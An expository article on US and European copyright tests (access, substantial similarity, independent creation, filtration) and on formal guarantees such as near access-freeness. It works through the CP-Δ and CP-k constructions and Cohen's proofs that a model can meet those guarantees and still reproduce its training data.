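# Formal guarantees against reproducing training data, and the legal tests of substantial similarity and independent creation

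## What copyright infringement requires, and where a generative model can copy

A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of existing works, such as books, photographs or songs, and produces new text, images or music in response to a request. For a limited time, copyright lets the author of an original work control who may copy it. Generative models raise copyright problems because developers train them on works still in copyright, and the models sometimes output passages or pictures that closely match their training data.

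Since 2023 computer scientists have proposed mathematical conditions under which such output should be impossible or very rare. The best known are near access-freeness, which requires a model to behave almost like one trained without the work, and differential privacy, which limits how much any single training item can change the result of a training algorithm. Other proposals limit memorization, meaning a model's retention of a training item in a form from which someone could reconstruct it. Judges instead decide whether somebody copied, and whether the copier took enough of the part that copyright protects. The formal definitions use the legal terms access, similarity and copying, so it helps to know what those words mean in court.

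For example, a language model's training data might include a novel by a living author. In one 50-word passage, a widow comes home from her husband's funeral and finds his coat still on its hook. A user of the model later receives a text containing that passage or something resembling it. The novel is clearly under copyright, which arose when the author wrote the words down and, in the United States, lasts until seventy years after the author's death.

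### Copying in fact

A US plaintiff must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, split the second requirement into "copying" and "unlawful appropriation" in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an eleven-judge decision about the opening notes of *Stairway to Heaven*. Copying concerns whether the defendant took anything from the work at all, and unlawful appropriation concerns whether the defendant took enough protected expression.

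Copying is not always infringement. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), Rural, a Kansas phone company, had refused to license its white pages to Feist, a publisher of larger regional directories, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Feist had plainly copied, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favor because copyright does not protect facts such as names, towns and phone numbers, and Rural had done nothing creative in listing them alphabetically.

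Few plaintiffs have planted entries to prove copying, so the usual proof is circumstantial. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (Lemley, 2024) traces this approach to a 1946 case, *Arnstein v. Porter*. If the defendant denies copying, the judge or jury may infer it from access together with similarity. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the earlier work, and it has become easy to show. Lemley, a Stanford law professor who also represents the image-model company Stability AI in court, writes that almost all modern cases assume access and are decided on similarity, since nearly every published work is somewhere online. In the Led Zeppelin trial, the guitarist Jimmy Page testified that he owned the album with the earlier song on it but did not know the song, and the jury found access.

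Access is easy for the novelist to prove if she can show that the novel was in the training data, but proving it doesn't help her much. Some courts used to apply an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity required. The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule in the Led Zeppelin case, overruling its own precedents. A developer who admits to training on the whole novel therefore faces the same similarity test as one who may have seen it only briefly.

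Similarity is evidence of copying only when chance resemblance is unlikely. Lemley points out that if two people ask the same image generator for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach, they will probably get somewhat similar pictures, though neither person copied the other. The resemblance comes from the shared idea and from the model's training.

This requirement rests on the rule that independent creation does not infringe. The Supreme Court illustrated the rule in *Feist* with two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. Neither poem is novel, but both are original, so each poet holds a copyright in his own. "Original" in copyright means only that the author made the work independently and with at least some minimal creativity. An appeals court had reasoned similarly in 1936 that a man who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn*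 and somehow composed it anew would be its author, and others could not copy his poem, though they could copy Keats's.

This makes copyright unusual. Two identical texts can have opposite legal status depending on how they were produced, so a criterion based only on outputs cannot distinguish independent creation from copying. Near access-freeness and differential privacy are both properties of the process that produces the output, which is the main reason people consider them candidates for a legal role.

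Infringement also generally carries strict liability. The owner need not prove that the defendant meant to copy or knew he was copying, and courts have held people liable for copying subconsciously. The poets escape liability because they didn't copy, not because they acted in good faith. The user of a language model doesn't clearly fit either case. She may never have heard of the novel, which makes her resemble the poets, but the tool's training data contained the passage, so the words may have reached her through an unbroken chain of copies. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) accepts that strict liability suggests such a user may always be liable, and notes that some legal scholars disagree, relying on case law that requires "some element of volition or causation". Cohen, a computer scientist, starts from the possible injustice to the user in developing a formal definition.

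### How courts judge similarity

Copying infringes only if the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Copyright protects the form an author gives to her content, but not ideas, facts or style. In the 50-word passage, the idea is a widow finding a dead man's coat, and anyone may write that scene. Copyright protects the novelist's sentences and, up to a point, the particular way she selected and ordered the details.

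Courts have no single method for drawing this line. One old approach, associated with the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, relies on an ordinary observer. The judge or jury decides whether a lay reader or viewer who was not looking for differences would recognise the later work as taken from the earlier one. This test is simple, but ordinary observers do not separate expression from ideas before they react.

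The Ninth Circuit uses two tests, and the plaintiff must pass both. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific elements, usually with expert witnesses, and only protected elements count. In the Led Zeppelin trial, the plaintiff's musicologist listed features common to the two songs, including a descending chromatic scale and three two-note sequences. The defence expert answered that this was like calling "crab" and "absent" similar because both contain the letters "ab". The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to the earlier song, but the claim failed because the jury also found that the songs were not substantially similar under the extrinsic test.

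The intrinsic test is subjective and left to the jury alone, which decides whether an ordinary observer would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel." The phrase comes from a 1970 Ninth Circuit case about greeting cards. The court agreed that most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were unprotectable in isolation, but found infringement when it considered the cards as a whole (Bloomberg Government, *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*).

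The Ninth Circuit may abandon that test. The photographer Jeff Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, over a tattoo that he said infringed his portrait of Miles Davis, and lost before a jury. A three-judge panel upheld the verdict in January 2026, but in June the court vacated that ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. Some judges have questioned whether the two-part framework puts copyright owners at a disadvantage, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), the announcement of a webinar at the University of Akron's law school. A defendant can win before trial on the extrinsic test, while an owner with a strong extrinsic case must still persuade a jury on the intrinsic one. At the argument in late September, Sedlik's counsel urged the judges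 to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no decision. A formal counterpart to "substantial similarity" would therefore have to match a legal test that differs between circuits and may soon change in one of the most important of them.

Software needed a more analytical method, and the Second Circuit adopted one, the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). The court first breaks the plaintiff's program down into levels of abstraction, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. At each level, it filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and public domain material. It then compares what is left with the defendant's program.

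In the passage about the coat, the levels of abstraction run from the exact words, through the sequence of details, to the bare situation of a bereaved wife at home. The filtration step removes that situation, along with stock phrases about grief. This leaves mostly the wording and the order of the details, and perhaps one striking image. A model output that shares only the situation reproduces nothing protected, however strongly it reminds readers of the novel.

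Courts now apply filtration well beyond software. Hong, in *Top Gun and all that jazz*, describes the Ninth Circuit's January 2026 decision in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures*, a dispute over the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, as a strict application of it. The result for a given work can also change over time. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, stress that courts filter as of the time of the alleged infringement, so an expressive element can lose protection by becoming a convention of its genre, and a fictional character can gain protection as later stories develop it. If a developer certified a model at training time, what counts as protected could change afterward.

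### Thick and thin protection

The more protected expression a work has left after filtration, the further its copyright reaches. Haviv and colleagues describe a spectrum from thin to thick protection. Protection is thin for works with little protected expression, such as a news report that mainly conveys facts, a standard product photograph, or a directory whose compiler made some creative choice of what to include. Only literal or near-identical copying infringes these works, a standard that courts have called "virtual identity". Works full of expressive choices, above all novels with developed characters and plots, get thick protection. Even a heavily reworded version of such a work can infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure. Taking these without the exact words is called non-literal copying.

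So the same edit can have different legal consequences depending on the work. Suppose a model outputs the 50-word passage with every third word replaced by a synonym. If the source is a news item about a road closure, the output is very probably lawful. If it is the coat passage, with the same details in the same order, the output may well infringe. Any measure based on matching words, or on the pixel distance between two images, will score such cases alike unless it also accounts for how thick the source's protection is.

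The plaintiff must show that the defendant took more than a trivial amount of protected expression, but no fixed word count sets the threshold. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court found that a magazine infringed by quoting about 300 words from the 200,000-word manuscript of President Ford's memoirs, partly because the quotations were the heart of the book. A novelist would have a decent case over 50 copied words if they were the book's famous closing lines, but probably not if they described a routine action. A model that output a complete 50-word poem would have copied the entire work.

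Even substantial copying of protected expression may be lawful under the separate defence of fair use, which allows some uses without permission, for example in criticism, research and parody. Judges weigh each case on factors that include the purpose of the use, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Fair use therefore depends on more than the text itself. A court could treat a reviewer who quotes the coat passage to criticise it differently from a publisher who prints it in a rival novel, even though both reproduce identical words.

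British courts ask whether the defendant copied the whole or a substantial part of the work, and judge "substantial" by quality more than quantity. EU courts ask whether the part reproduced is itself original, meaning that it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that an eleven-word extract could qualify.

### A model as a probability distribution

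The formal work treats a generative model as a rule that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible output y. The same prompt can therefore yield different outputs.

A language model builds its output in steps, assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text at each one. The probability of a complete passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so modest-looking changes at each step can separate a model that will never reproduce a passage from one that does so routinely. For simplicity, this example treats each of the 50 words about the coat as one step. A model trained without the novel might give each word a probability of around 0.1, so the whole passage would have a probability of about 1 in 10^50 and in practice would never appear. If training has raised the probability of each word to 0.9, the model produces the passage about once in 200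 attempts. At 0.99 per word, it does so about six times in ten.

Near versions of the exact passage may infringe too. Cohen writes SubSim(c) for the set of all works substantially similar to a copyrighted work c. The chance of a legally troublesome output on prompt x is p(SubSim(c)|x), the sum of the probabilities of everything in that set. This chance depends heavily on the prompt. A user can get nearly any model to output the coat passage by typing it in and asking for it back, and Cohen observes that the copying is then clearly the user's fault. A guarantee that no prompt will produce protected text is therefore impossible for a useful model, and the interesting definitions are meant to specify which prompts or users they cover.

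### Three places where copying may occur

The first place copying can occur is in the training data. To train a model, a developer downloads or scans works, cleans them, and stores them in datasets. These are literal copies of entire novels, so nobody needs a similarity test to find them, and the dispute is about permission or fair use. Haviv and colleagues report general agreement that digitising a work is copying, and they think fair use probably covers it where the purpose is to train a generative model, as some US courts have begun to hold. A mathematical guarantee about the finished model does not bear on these copies. If the developer had taken the novel from a pirate site, even a perfect guarantee against output of the coat passage would not change the legal status of that download.

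The next place a model may copy a work is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine p(y|x). US law defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the aid of a machine. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that weights can meet this definition. In their view, if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a particular training item, the model has memorized that item and may contain a copy of it. A German court took a similar view in a case against OpenAI. If this view is right, anyone who distributes the model's weights is distributing copies of the memorized works, even if no user ever sees the coat passage.

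Haviv and colleagues disagree. They reason that a PDF file is a copy because standard software opens it reliably, whereas an encrypted PDF to which nobody holds the key arguably is not, though it holds the same information. They consider getting text out of weights closer to the encrypted case, because it often takes a prompt that already contains part of the work. They cite an experiment in which researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book. The analogy seems strongest for passages that come out only under elaborate prompting. It is much weaker for a passage that the model produces six times in ten when given the opening line, since anyone can type that prompt.

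Outputs are the third place where copying can occur, and the one where the tests of access, similarity and independent creation apply in the usual way. Most formal guarantees address outputs, either directly, by restricting p(y|x), or through a restriction on training that limits what any later output can reveal. The distinction between weights and outputs matters in practice. If a developer filters a deployed model's responses to block any that match a known book, users never receive the coat passage, but it is exactly as recoverable from the weights as before, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter.

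The division into three places is a simplification. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the generative-AI supply chain into eight stages, from the creation of the original works through datasets, training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to deployment and generation. They find copyright questions at every stage. A different company often controls each stage, so the party who could meet a formal criterion may not be the one the copyright owner sues.

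### What it would mean to stand in for a legal test

The claim that a mathematical condition could serve as a copyright test can mean any of three things, each with different arguments for and against it.

The boldest-sounding version is a sufficient condition for non-infringement, meaning that if a model meets the criterion, its outputs do not infringe. Such a criterion may be stricter than the law without being wrong. It could suppress every text about a widow and a coat, and this would only make the model less useful. But a single counterexample would refute it, such as a model that meets the condition and still outputs the coat passage to an innocent user. Formal guarantees also usually show that an infringing output is rare, whereas a court judges each output brought before it. At one chance in a million per request, a billion requests will produce about a thousand infringing outputs.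 Cohen disclaims any absolute shield against liability and compares "provable copyright protection" to the cryptographer's "provable security", which means proving specific properties that limit risk in specific settings.

A more modest use is as evidence. The developer might train a second model without the novel and show that it produces the coat passage just as often, perhaps because the words are a string of clichés. That would support a defence that the output did not derive from the novel. Or the novelist might show that the real model gives the passage a probability of 0.6 and the comparison model 10^-50, which would be about as good a proof of copying as Rural's four planted listings. Such evidence can be useful even if imperfect, since a judge or jury weighs it with everything else. But both showings concern only copying in fact, and Rural lost its case even though it proved that.

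The third claim is that judges could apply the criterion in place of the substantial similarity test. To do so without changing the law, the criterion would have to flag what infringes and clear what does not. That would require separating ideas from expression, adjusting for thick and thin protection, and tracking a filtration boundary that moves over time. Cohen's framework does not attempt this. It treats SubSim as a black box that the mathematics never computes, and a reader may take it to stand for the opinion of a typical judge or jury. The proofs hold however SubSim is defined, but a court that adopted the definition would still have to decide whether the text about the coat was substantially similar to the novelist's.

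## Near access-freeness: the guarantee, and the proofs that it permits copying

A model trained without the novel cannot have copied from it, even if by chance it produced the coat passage word for word. A developer who wants to train on the novel might settle for a model that behaves almost as if the novel had never been in the data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines this property as near access-freeness and gives algorithms for building models that have it. Cohen has since proved that a model can meet the definition and still output its training data verbatim. The two results are consistent because the guarantee is weaker than it looks.

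### The definition

The definition compares the real model with a safe model, safe_c, whose training data did not include a given work c. The most literal way to get a safe model is to delete c from the dataset and retrain. That takes a separate training run for every copyrighted work, so it is mostly useful as a thought experiment. Vyas and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as training only on material older than c, or on a small collection that somebody has checked item by item for licences and expired copyrights. Cohen warns that a licence check is not enough, because a licensed film script of a novel still contains the novel's expression, and a model trained on the script could reproduce that expression for people who have no licence.

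For a prompt x and an output y, the ratio p(y|x) / safe_c(y|x) is how many times likelier the real model is to produce y. Expressed in bits, each bit is a factor of two. The largest value over all the outputs the real model can produce is the max-KL divergence:

Δmax( p(·|x) ‖ safe_c(·|x) ) = max over y of log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe_c(y|x) ]

The model p is k_x-near access-free on the prompt x if this number is at most k_x for every copyrighted work c in the training data. It is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if the same bound k holds for all prompts. One of the two main counterexamples depends on the difference between k_x and k.

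The bound k limits only increases in an output's probability relative to the safe model, so a model may make any output rarer or drop it entirely. This suits copyright, since a memorized passage is a text that training has made too likely. The definition doesn't cover the weights. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could meet it with the entire training set encoded in its weights, as long as its outputs stay close to those of the safe models. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't answer the argument that the weights are themselves a copy.

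They take c to be a single work, roughly the size of one output, rather than an artist's whole body of work. A picture that draws on all of a painter's work, but on no particular painting, has taken only style. They leave open how far courts would accept closeness to an access-free model as a defence, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that treating it as one gets the law wrong.

### What k bits allow

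If the largest log-ratio is at most k, then p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(y|x) for every single output y. Adding up both sides over any set E of outputs gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(E|x)

This event bound makes the guarantee legally interesting. Let E be SubSim(c), the set of everything substantially similar to c. Then the real model's chance of producing something substantially similar to c is at most 2^k times the chance that a model without access to c would do so by accident.

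In the running example, the model trained without the novel gives the coat passage a probability of 10^-50, or 0.1 per word. That is a surprisal of 166 bits, where surprisal means the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability. Suppose a court would also object to any text that matches at least 45 of the 50 words in place. If each word is an independent draw, the safe model produces such a text with probability 1.3 × 10^-39, a surprisal of 129 bits. The event bound then gives:

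| k (bits) | Chance of the exact passage, at most | Chance of at least 45 matching words, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^-50 | 3 × 10^-39 |
| 10 | 10^-47 | 1.3 × 10^-36 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^-20 | 1.6 × 10^-9 |
| 130 | 1.4 × 10^-11 | no limit |
| 170 | no limit | no limit |

A model that has memorized the passage, giving each word probability 0.9, is 158 bits away from the safe model, so any k below 158 rules it out. As the last rows show, once k reaches the surprisal of the output to be prevented, the bound is 1 or more and excludes nothing. The broader the set of texts a court would find too similar, the smaller the k at which this happens.

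Real passages seem to be somewhat more surprising than this invented one. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, computed the surprisal of 758 protected passages, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), under a model trained without them. The median was 295 bits, and it was 231 bits for 50-token stretches prompted with the true preceding text. Vijayavallabh also proves that a budget of k bits permits a model that always outputs the work if and only if k is at least the work's surprisal. This holds for a family of divergences that includes max-KL.

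Vyas and colleagues also offer ordinary KL divergence as an alternative to max-KL. It averages the log-ratio over the outputs the real model produces, whereas max-KL takes the largest, so KL can stay low even when one output has a very high log-ratio. Suppose a model answers some prompt with the coat passage half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model. Its max-KL divergence is 165 bits, but its KL divergence is 82 bits because the other half of its answers pull the average down. This model passes a KL test at k = 100, whereas a max-KL limit of 100 would cap the passage's probability at about 10^-20.

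Vyas and colleagues derive an event bound from the KL version by assuming that the log-ratio stays within a factor 1 ± ε of its mean, except with probability δ. The bound is then 2^((1+ε)k) · safe_c(E|x) + δ. In the half-and-half model, the log-ratio is 165 on half the answers and −1 on the other half. Neither value is close to the mean, so the assumption fails for any useful ε.

Practical systems tend to use the weaker version. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026), for example, distributes a KL budget across the tokens of an answer. By the chain rule, the divergences at each step add up to the divergence of the whole text, so the total budget grows with the length of the answer. At 1.2 bits per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 240 bits, which is more than the surprisal of the median 50-token stretch.

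For any k, the bound allows a model to reproduce a passage that appears in the prompt, because the safe model will reproduce it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

### Two models and their overlap

Meeting the definition seems to require knowing what every safe model would do. The algorithm CP-Δ gets by with two. (CP stands for copy protection, and Δ for the chosen divergence.)

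Assume for now that each copyrighted work appears in only one item of the training data. The developer splits the dataset into two halves, D₁ and D₂, and trains a model on each, q₁ and q₂, by whatever method she likes. The novel is in one half only, say D₁, so q₂ is a safe model for it. For a work in D₂, the safe model is q₁. Neither is fit for release on its own, since q₂ may have memorized works in D₂. She needs a model that is close to both, and CP-Δ builds it by giving each output the smaller of the two probabilities and rescaling:

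p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the minima over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. A passage that only q₁ has memorized is likely under q₁ but nearly impossible under q₂, so the minimum is q₂'s tiny probability.

The minimum is never larger than either probability, so p(y|x) ≤ q₁(y|x) / Z(x), and the same holds for q₂. The log-ratio of p to either model is therefore at most log₂(1/Z(x)) bits for every output, which means that p is k_x-NAF with k_x = log₂(1/Z(x)).

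It remains to find Z(x). Write m(y) for the smaller of the two probabilities of y. Then |q₁(y) − q₂(y)| equals (q₁(y) − m(y)) + (q₂(y) − m(y)), because one of these two terms is always zero and the other is the gap. Summing over all y, the right-hand side is 2 − 2Z(x). The left-hand side is twice the total variation distance TV, a standard measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common. So Z(x) = 1 − TV, and

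k_x ≤ log₂ [ 1 / (1 − TV(q₁(·|x), q₂(·|x))) ]

The bound can be small even if the two models are not very similar. It is 1 bit at a distance of 0.5, 6.6 bits at 0.99, and 20 bits at 0.999999, which is far below the 166 bits of the coat passage. If the models have no output in common, Z(x) is zero and the combined model does not exist.

For the KL divergence, CP-Δ replaces the minimum with the geometric mean √(q₁(y|x) · q₂(y|x)), again divided by its sum Z(x). The divergences from p to q₁ and from p to q₂ cannot be negative, so the larger is at most their sum. That sum is twice the average of log₂ [ p / √(q₁q₂) ]. Since p is √(q₁q₂) divided by Z(x), the ratio in brackets is 1/Z(x) for every output, and the sum is exactly 2 log₂(1/Z(x)). Z(x) equals 1 − H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1, so k_x ≤ −2 log₂(1 − H²).

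Vyas and colleagues illustrate both versions with two copyrighted works, C₁ and C₂, one in each half of the data. The model trained on the first half, q₁, outputs C₁ half the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary distribution q that never yields either work. The model trained on the second half, q₂, does the same with C₂. For C₁ the two models' probabilities are 0.5 and 0, so the minimum is 0, and likewise for C₂. For any other output y, both models have probability 0.5 · q(y), so the minimum is also 0.5 · q(y). These minimums add up to Z = 0.5, and after rescaling, the combined model is q, which never outputs C₁ or C₂.

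In this example p is exactly twice as likely as q₁ to give any ordinary output, so the true divergence is 1 bit, for max-KL and KL alike. The total variation distance and the squared Hellinger distance are both 0.5. The max-KL bound gives −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, which is exact. The KL bound gives 2 bits, twice the true value. (The paper attributes the factor of two to the max-KL bound, but putting in the numbers shows that it belongs to the other one.)

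The example uses exact zeros, but the two recipes give different results when the ordinary distribution q gives the memorized work a small positive probability. Suppose q yields the coat passage with probability 10^-50. The minimum gives the combined model the same probability, while the geometric mean gives it 10^-25, because the distribution that memorized the passage yields it with probability near 1. Both probabilities are negligible in practice. But for a memorized phrase of five words, which q would produce once in 100,000 attempts, the minimum gives one in 100,000 and the geometric mean gives about one in 320.

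Vyas and colleagues also prove that the method does little damage when the two models are similar. In the max-KL version, the total variation distance from p to either q₁ or q₂ is at most the distance between q₁ and q₂. If the models differ by 1 percent, and that 1 percent consists of verbatim copies, the combined model differs from each by about 1 percent and the copies disappear. But the proof covers only the comparison with models trained on half the data, not what the developer loses by not training one model on all of it.

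It helps here that the definition limits only increases in an output's probability. In an example from the paper's appendix, a model trained on a certain image outputs it with a small probability μ, and a model trained without it does so with probability μ². With μ = 0.01, these rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. CP-Δ combines the two models into one that outputs the image at a rate of 1.01 in 10,000, and no output's probability exceeds what either original model gives it by more than about 0.014 bits, a factor of 1.01. If the definition also limited decreases, any combined model would have to differ from one of the original models by a factor of at least ten on that image.

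### Rejection sampling, and works that occur several times

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute for a language model. CP-k avoids the sum and lets the developer keep a model p trained on all the data. She still trains q₁ and q₂ on the halves, but uses them only to check p's outputs. To answer a prompt x, CP-k draws an output y from p and computes log₂(p(y|x) / q(y|x)) for both q₁ and q₂. If both values are at most a threshold k, it returns y. Otherwise it discards y and draws again.

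The guarantee follows in a couple of lines. Let ν(x) be the probability that a single draw passes. The chance that a draw is y and passes is at most 2^k · q(y|x) for each check model q, because an output with a higher probability than that fails the test. The final distribution is the distribution of passing draws, which divides by ν(x). So the result is near access-free with

k_x ≤ k + log₂(1/ν(x))

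Suppose p answers a prompt about the novel with the coat passage 60 percent of the time and with harmless text otherwise. With a threshold of 20 bits, the passage fails, because p gives it a probability 165 bits above that of the model without the novel. If the harmless answers pass, ν is 0.4, the model needs 2.5 draws on average, and k_x is at most 21.3 bits. The event bound then limits the passage's chance to below 3 × 10^-44. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the median of the log-ratio, so that half the draws pass and the second term adds only one bit. In a smoother variant, an output slightly over the threshold still has some chance of passing. With k = 0 and p = q₁, this variant gives exactly the normalized minimum of CP-Δ.

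Filtering takes extra computing time and changes the model's answers. The average number of draws is 1/ν(x), and the total variation distance between the filtered model and p is at most 1 − ν(x). When nearly all of p's probability on a prompt falls on memorized outputs, ν(x) is close to zero and the loop runs for a very long time. As ν(x) approaches zero, k_x grows without limit.

The argument so far assumes that each work appears in a single item. Suppose a famous passage also appears in reviews, and both halves of the dataset contain it. Both models may then produce it 60 percent of the time. Because their outputs are similar, the total variation distance can be close to 0 and k_x close to 0 bits, while the combined model still copies the passage 60 percent of the time. The calculation is correct, but the "safe" model was also trained on the passage.

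Vyas and colleagues handle works that appear in several items by using more shards. If at most m items contain a work's expression, the developer divides the data into m + 1 parts. At least one part must be free of the work, so the model trained on that part can serve as its safe model. CP-Δ takes either the minimum over all m + 1 models or the (m + 1)-th root of their product, and the bounds become log₂(1/Z) and (m + 1) log₂(1/Z), respectively. CP-k works unchanged with the longer list of check models. But a passage quoted in 99 places would need 100 parts, and each model would be trained on only 1 percent of the data. Vyas and colleagues also suggest grouping the data by content or author, so that everything sharing a work's expression is left out together, though they expect such grouping to be approximate in practice.

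### A prompt that holds only ideas

Cohen proves in Theorem 3.4 that, with some underlying training methods, the version of CP-Δ that uses the minimum produces a model that returns a copyrighted work verbatim when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. Cohen credits the observation behind the theorem to Thomas Steinke.

The training method in the proof builds a model from an ordinary model and a lookup table. The ordinary model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The table lists, for each description of ideas, the works in the training data that have those ideas. If the prompt matches an entry, the combined model returns a work from that entry. Otherwise it uses the ordinary model to answer.

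When CP-Δ is applied to this method, a user who types nothing protected can still get the novelist's words every time. The novelist's passage is in D₁, and the user types a prompt that matches its ideas, in which a widow returns from a funeral and finds her husband's coat. The table of q₁ has an entry for this prompt, so q₁ returns the passage with probability 1. The table of q₂ has none, so q₂ answers with its ordinary model, which gives the passage probability 10^-50. The minimum of the two probabilities is 10^-50 for the passage and 0 for every other text, because q₁ never produces any other text. Dividing by Z(x) = 10^-50 raises the probability of the passage to 1.

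The CP-Δ theorem still holds, but its bound rules nothing out. On this prompt the two models have a total variation distance of 1 − 10^-50, so k_x is 166 bits, and the upper bound on the probability of outputting the passage is 2^166 times 10^-50, which is 1. On prompts that match nothing in the table, k_x may be tiny, so averaging it over ordinary prompts would not reveal the problem. Under the same construction, CP-k by contrast discards the passage on every draw, and Cohen notes that the model then sometimes fails to terminate.

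The theorem requires the work's ideas to be unique in the dataset. If D₂ contained another story with the same premise, each model would return its own story, the minimum would be zero everywhere, and the combined model could not produce any output.

How far the failure extends beyond lookup tables depends on how much probability the memorizing model gives the passage. Suppose q₁ returns the passage 99 percent of the time and otherwise returns ordinary texts that are at least as likely under q₂. Then Z(x) is about 0.01 and the combined model gives the passage a probability of 10^-48, so the remaining 1 percent keeps the guarantee effective. When CP-Δ is applied to whole texts, a passage this long gets through only if q₁ gives almost no probability to any other answer.

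But nobody can compute the minimum over whole texts, so in practice it is taken word by word. This version can fail under much weaker conditions. Suppose that at each word q₂ gives the novelist's next word a probability of 0.1, and q₁ gives it 0.999. The minimum for that word is 0.1, and the minima for all other words add up to at most 0.001. After rescaling, the novelist's word has a probability of at least 0.99, and the combined model produces the whole passage about six times in ten. If q₁ gives each word 0.99, that chance can fall to about one in 120, and at 0.9 to about one in 10^15. So the word-by-word version suppresses loose memorization very well but hardly suppresses near-perfect memorization. Cohen suspects that something similar explains a successful attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected in this way.

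### A fixed k and many questions

CP-Δ lets k_x depend on the prompt. Requiring the same small k for all prompts would rule out the lookup table, but it would not prevent copying. Cohen proves in Theorem 3.5 that for any k above zero, however small, there is a k-NAF model from which a user can recover the entire training dataset.

The safe model in the proof returns random bits whatever the prompt, so it had no access to any work. For k of 1 or more, the leaking model treats the prompt as a position in the dataset and returns the next k bits, with k rounded down to a whole number. With k = 8, the safe model produces any given string of eight bits with probability 1/256, and the leaking model produces the string at that position with probability 1. The ratio is 256, or 2⁸, which is the most that the condition allows. Eight bits encode one character of plain English text, so a user can extract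 the coat passage with about 280 prompts.

For smaller k, the model returns a single bit per question and leaks the dataset through a slight bias toward the correct bit. Let β = 2^k − 1. The model returns 1 with probability (1 + β)/2 if the dataset's bit at the requested position is 1, and with probability (1 − β)/2 if it is 0. The likelier answer is 1 + β = 2^k times as probable as under a fair coin, so the model is k-NAF for every prompt.

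For k = 0.1, β is 0.072, and the likelier answer has a probability of 0.536 instead of 0.5. A single answer reveals almost nothing about the dataset, but the user can ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−nβ²/2). Asking about 5,400 times for each bit reduces this bound to one in a million. The coat passage has about 2,240 bits, so recovering it takes about 12 million questions, with a chance of at most about 0.2 percent that at least one bit is wrong. At one question per second, that is 140 days. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the length of the dataset and with 1/k, which is enough for the theorem.

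A coin-flipper is an unrealistic generative model, but Cohen notes that the proof also works with more realistic safe models, by hiding the dataset in a bias in the hashes of the model's answers. A hash is a function that turns any text into a fixed number of scrambled bits. A model could write normal prose while slightly favouring answers whose hash matches the next bit of the dataset, and a reader would not notice.

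The definition allows this because it limits each answer separately. If every answer is within a factor of 2^k of the safe model, then m answers together are within a factor of 2^(mk), and in general no tighter bound holds. At k = 0.1, the joint allowance reaches the 166 bits of the coat passage after 1,661 answers. From then on, the event bound no longer limits the user's chance of piecing the passage together.

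### Tainted training and a chosen work

Both theorems would be less interesting if the user were to blame for the copying. Cohen's definition of tainted training identifies cases in which the user cannot be to blame. A training method is tainted if there is one fixed user who, for every dataset and every work w in it, knowing only the ideas of w, obtains something substantially similar to a work in that dataset with a probability above 0.99. Because the user's strategy is fixed before anyone chooses the dataset, it cannot contain the protected expression, so the copied words must have come from the model.

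A method that ignores its data and always returns the same model is not tainted, at least if two works can share the same ideas but be written so differently that nothing is similar to both. If one of these works is in the dataset and is swapped for the other, the user still has the same ideas and the same model, so the distribution of her results does not change. Since no result can match both works, her chances of matching each one add up to at most one, and they cannot both be above one half.

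Near access-freeness does not rule out tainted training. Cohen derives this from both constructions, the lookup table (when the works' ideas are distinct) and the biased coin. The biased-coin result holds for every k, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a stricter k.

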